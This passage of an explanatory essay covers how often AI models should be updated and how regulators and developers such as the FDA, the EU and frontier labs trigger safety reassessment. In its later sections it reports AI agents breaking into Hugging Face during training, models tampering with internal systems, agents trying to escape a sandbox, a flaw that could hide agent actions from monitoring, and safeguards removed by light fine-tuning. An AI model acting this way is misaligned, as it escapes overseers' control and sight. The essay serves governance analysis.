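The model treats *c* as fixed, but a release that combines more changes probably carries more risk. Suppose *c* = *a* + *bT*, where *a* is the harm that comes with any release and *b* is the harm added by each day of changes. The harm per day from releases is then *a*/*T* + *b*. Since *b* is the same at every interval, it doesn't affect the best interval, which is √(2*a*/*g*). If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.075, a release after 20 days still carries a harm of 2, but the best interval is now 10 days.

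Much of the disagreement about speed is about the size of *a*. People who favour small, frequent releases think it is close to zero, because automated tests and rollback make releasing easy and safe. People who favour aviation's methods think it is large, because every new version needs fresh verification and leaves engineers less time to learn about the old one. The DORA surveys can't settle this, since they don't show what happens when the same team changes its pace. For language models, *a* is probably small for a change to one tool and large for new weights.

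### Why the model fails for irreversible harm

The formula uses only average harm, so it can give the same update interval for a rare disaster and a steady nuisance. Suppose each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster as harmful as 20,000 hours of lost service. The expected harm is two hours per release, the same as if every release caused a two-hour outage, and the formula gives an interval of 20 days in both cases. A company can recover from a two-hour outage and learn from it before the next release. In the disaster case, ten years of releases carry a 1.8% risk of harm that quicker bug-fixing could not make up for.

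The best interval between updates also depends on the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. The best interval is 63 days if that chance is 1 in 1,000 and six days if it is 1 in 100,000. A developer can't tell from its release record which figure is right, since even establishing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

A developer could instead limit the total risk first and use the formula only within that limit. If each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, keeping the ten-year risk below 1% allows about 100 releases, or one every 36 days. The developer must still estimate the risk per release, but the limit prevents them from accepting a greater chance of catastrophe in exchange for fewer minor faults.

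Delaying an update can also cause irreversible harm. The software correction for the Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia arrived too late to prevent the deaths of 28 soldiers. A limit that delayed every change equally would make such cases more common.

### Separating urgent fixes from new capabilities

Urgent fixes and new capabilities have very different values of *c* and *g*. Suppose security fixes cause an expected harm of 0.02 per release, and the harm from leaving them out grows by 0.04 per day. The best interval between releases is then one day. If new capabilities cause an expected harm of 8 per release, and the harm from doing without them grows by only 0.0025 per day, their best interval is 80 days. If the developer ships both together, the best interval is about 19 days. Security holes then stay open for weeks, and risky new capabilities arrive about four times as often as they would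 on their own best schedule. The average daily harm is 0.83, compared with 0.24 if the developer ships them separately.

This works only if engineers recognise which fixes are urgent, and in February nobody recognised that the Brotli fix was. Moving fast is also risky. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage happened while engineers were responding to a security flaw, and the step that caused it only turned something off. Even an urgent fix should therefore go to a small share of users first, if only for an hour.

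Safety updates are hardest to separate from capability updates when both change the model's weights. Training a model to be safer alters the same weights as training it to be more capable, so customers usually get both changes or neither. The developer can often add a filter or withdraw a permission without waiting for the next model.

### When a change needs fresh approval

Regulators also have to decide which changes can go ahead immediately. US law generally requires a medical device maker to get new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But under the FDA's software guidance, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, usually needs no new clearance.

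Since December 2022, the law has also let makers agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, how the maker will develop and test it, and how it could affect safety. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without asking again, as long as they pass the agreed tests.

Suppose a program looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fresh test set. The maker then doesn't have to apply again for each of these changes, but it must describe them precisely beforehand. An AI company could do that for a filter, but it would be very hard for the next general-purpose model, because the company may not know what the model can do until after training.

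UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. It must then determine whether each update affects an approved system, such as the brakes, or any other function needed for safe operation. If the approval no longer fits the updated vehicle, the manufacturer must apply to extend it. A failed installation must leave the vehicle with its old software or in a safe state. The regulation did not govern Tesla's version 10.3 because the United States doesn't apply it.

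The rules for general-purpose AI rely much more on developers' own judgement. Developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the code. OpenAI reassesses a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Further training, new uses or a serious incident could each do this. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

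Under the code, a developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The developer then sends its report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office doesn't approve models in advance, but the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each developer explains in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore set a high threshold, although the public can see it and object. California can still act afterwards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the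 Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Companies also set their own rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". These levels give clear triggers, but an update can raise the risk considerably without moving a model to the next level. OpenAI partly addresses this by running lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

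Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause, and it now relies on public assessments called Risk Reports. It planned to publish one every three to six months, with an extra discussion if it released a significantly more capable model in between. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside review of these reports.

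A reassessment can change the conclusion, sometimes only slightly. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving its own models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

| Rules | Main trigger for reassessment | Who decides | Are small changes added up? |
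|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, outside an agreed plan | Maker judges the change, FDA clears it | Yes, since the last clearance |
| UN Regulation 156 | Update that affects an approved system | Manufacturer judges the change, authority extends the approval | No general rule |
| EU code | Reason to doubt the earlier assessment, plus six-monthly reviews | Developer, with AI Office oversight | Partly, since the last report |
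| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Developer, by its published criteria | No rule for adding up risk |
| OpenAI | Higher capability level, material change or serious incident | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Partly, since the last report |
| Anthropic | Regular reports, and significantly more capable models | Company leaders, with some outside review | Partly, since the last report |

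### How small changes add up

Whether small changes add up depends mostly on which earlier version developers compare against. Suppose a rule allows any update that lowers a test score by no more than one point. If developers compare each version with the previous one, ten updates can take the score from 95 to 85 without breaking the rule. If they compare each version with the last approved one, which scored 95, the rule blocks the second one-point drop.

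The FDA's baseline for comparison is the last cleared version, so the comparison includes every change made since then. The agency also asks makers with a change control plan to consider the combined effect of the planned changes. The EU code uses a similar baseline, because developers check whether a model has materially changed since its last report. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements as a reason for a full assessment. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic launches about seven models in six months.

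None of these rules adds up the risk itself across updates, as the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 does across changes to a nuclear plant. To do this, developers would need a credible estimate of the risk each update adds, which they don't have for new weights.

The EU code also lets developers skip a six-monthly update in some cases. OpenAI lists three: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the company considers it similarly safe or safer. Skipping a report on a model that is about to be replaced makes sense if its successor gets a full assessment. The last exemption depends on a "no worse" claim, which tests can support for common failures but not for very rare ones.

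### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step of the reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that the argument must be about results. The developer must explain why passing its tests makes the system safe, not just list the tests it ran. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

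The safety case also has to state the conditions under which it holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model, which aims to show that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million per year. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the original computing power. If later changes exceed either limit, the developer has to prepare a new case.

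This adds up small changes, since ten updates that each use 1% of the original computing power would use up the training allowance. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with only ten training examples. A better allowance would combine a limit on computing power with tests that could end the case early.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, including one for systems that change over time. That template's main claims are that the planned changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. Assessors look for reasons to doubt each claim, called "defeaters", such as tests that covered too few situations. The developer must answer each defeater or accept less confidence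 in the claim.

Arguments about the change process can remain valid through many updates, like the evidence of production excellence in a British nuclear safety case. But evidence about how the model behaves may stop being valid whenever the weights change.

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed linking parts of an AI safety case to live measurements, so that the developer learns when a claim has stopped being true. Suppose a case depends on a filter that catches at least 99% of requests for help with weapons. If outside testers find a new kind of request that gets past it 5% of the time, software marks that claim and every conclusion that relies on it as unsupported. The developer then has to repair the filter, restrict access or find another argument. The method works well for things people can measure often, but it can't warn of a fault that has not yet had any observable effect.

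Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case, with numbered claims that support an overall conclusion. One claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes a severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, the earlier models' record would be least useful for the most capable new model. The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so readers can't combine them into a numerical bound.

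Safety cases can also give false reassurance, because weak arguments may look convincing when they are long and well organised. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. A developer that releases models every few weeks would need reviewers who can find the weak arguments within that time.

### Safety cases for training runs

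A safety case written for release comes too late for a model that causes harm during development, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A model also changes during training, so approval at the start may not cover it a week later. After that incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tested smaller models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff were expected to pause activity after a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false.

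OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models grow. The immediate requirement it proposed was therefore weaker than the safety cases used in nuclear power and aviation.

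OpenAI's guidelines would give several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, a veto over each run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that these managers' performance reviews would cover the safety case and any incidents, and that training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers would measure whether models recognise tests and set limits that block further training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

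thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called them a major improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubted that they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model. The post objects to relying on lists of possible dangers, since a list may omit the important one. It also argues that an attempt by a model to cause harm should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is similar to the NRC's reason for studying precursors, and it would give developers more evidence about rare failures than waiting for actual harm.

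OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after the statement. It had tightened security and cut off internet access, and teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the new environment. On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

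By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. On 16 November, it signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR's work includes OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

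These assessors can criticise a safety case, but OpenAI's managers still decide whether training continues. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

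On 30 November, Anthropic announced a safety delay that affected both training and releases. The company raised its safety and security standards and now plans to start training its next model in January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards. Amodei promised to extend the training delay if the company had not made enough progress by January.

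Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei proposed that an industry-wide rule start at 60 to 90 days, which would limit a company to between four and six rounds of models building better models each year, even if training took no time. He also wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal use, and to let regulators block either. Regulators would then have the final say instead of the companies, as they already do for aircraft and many medical devices.
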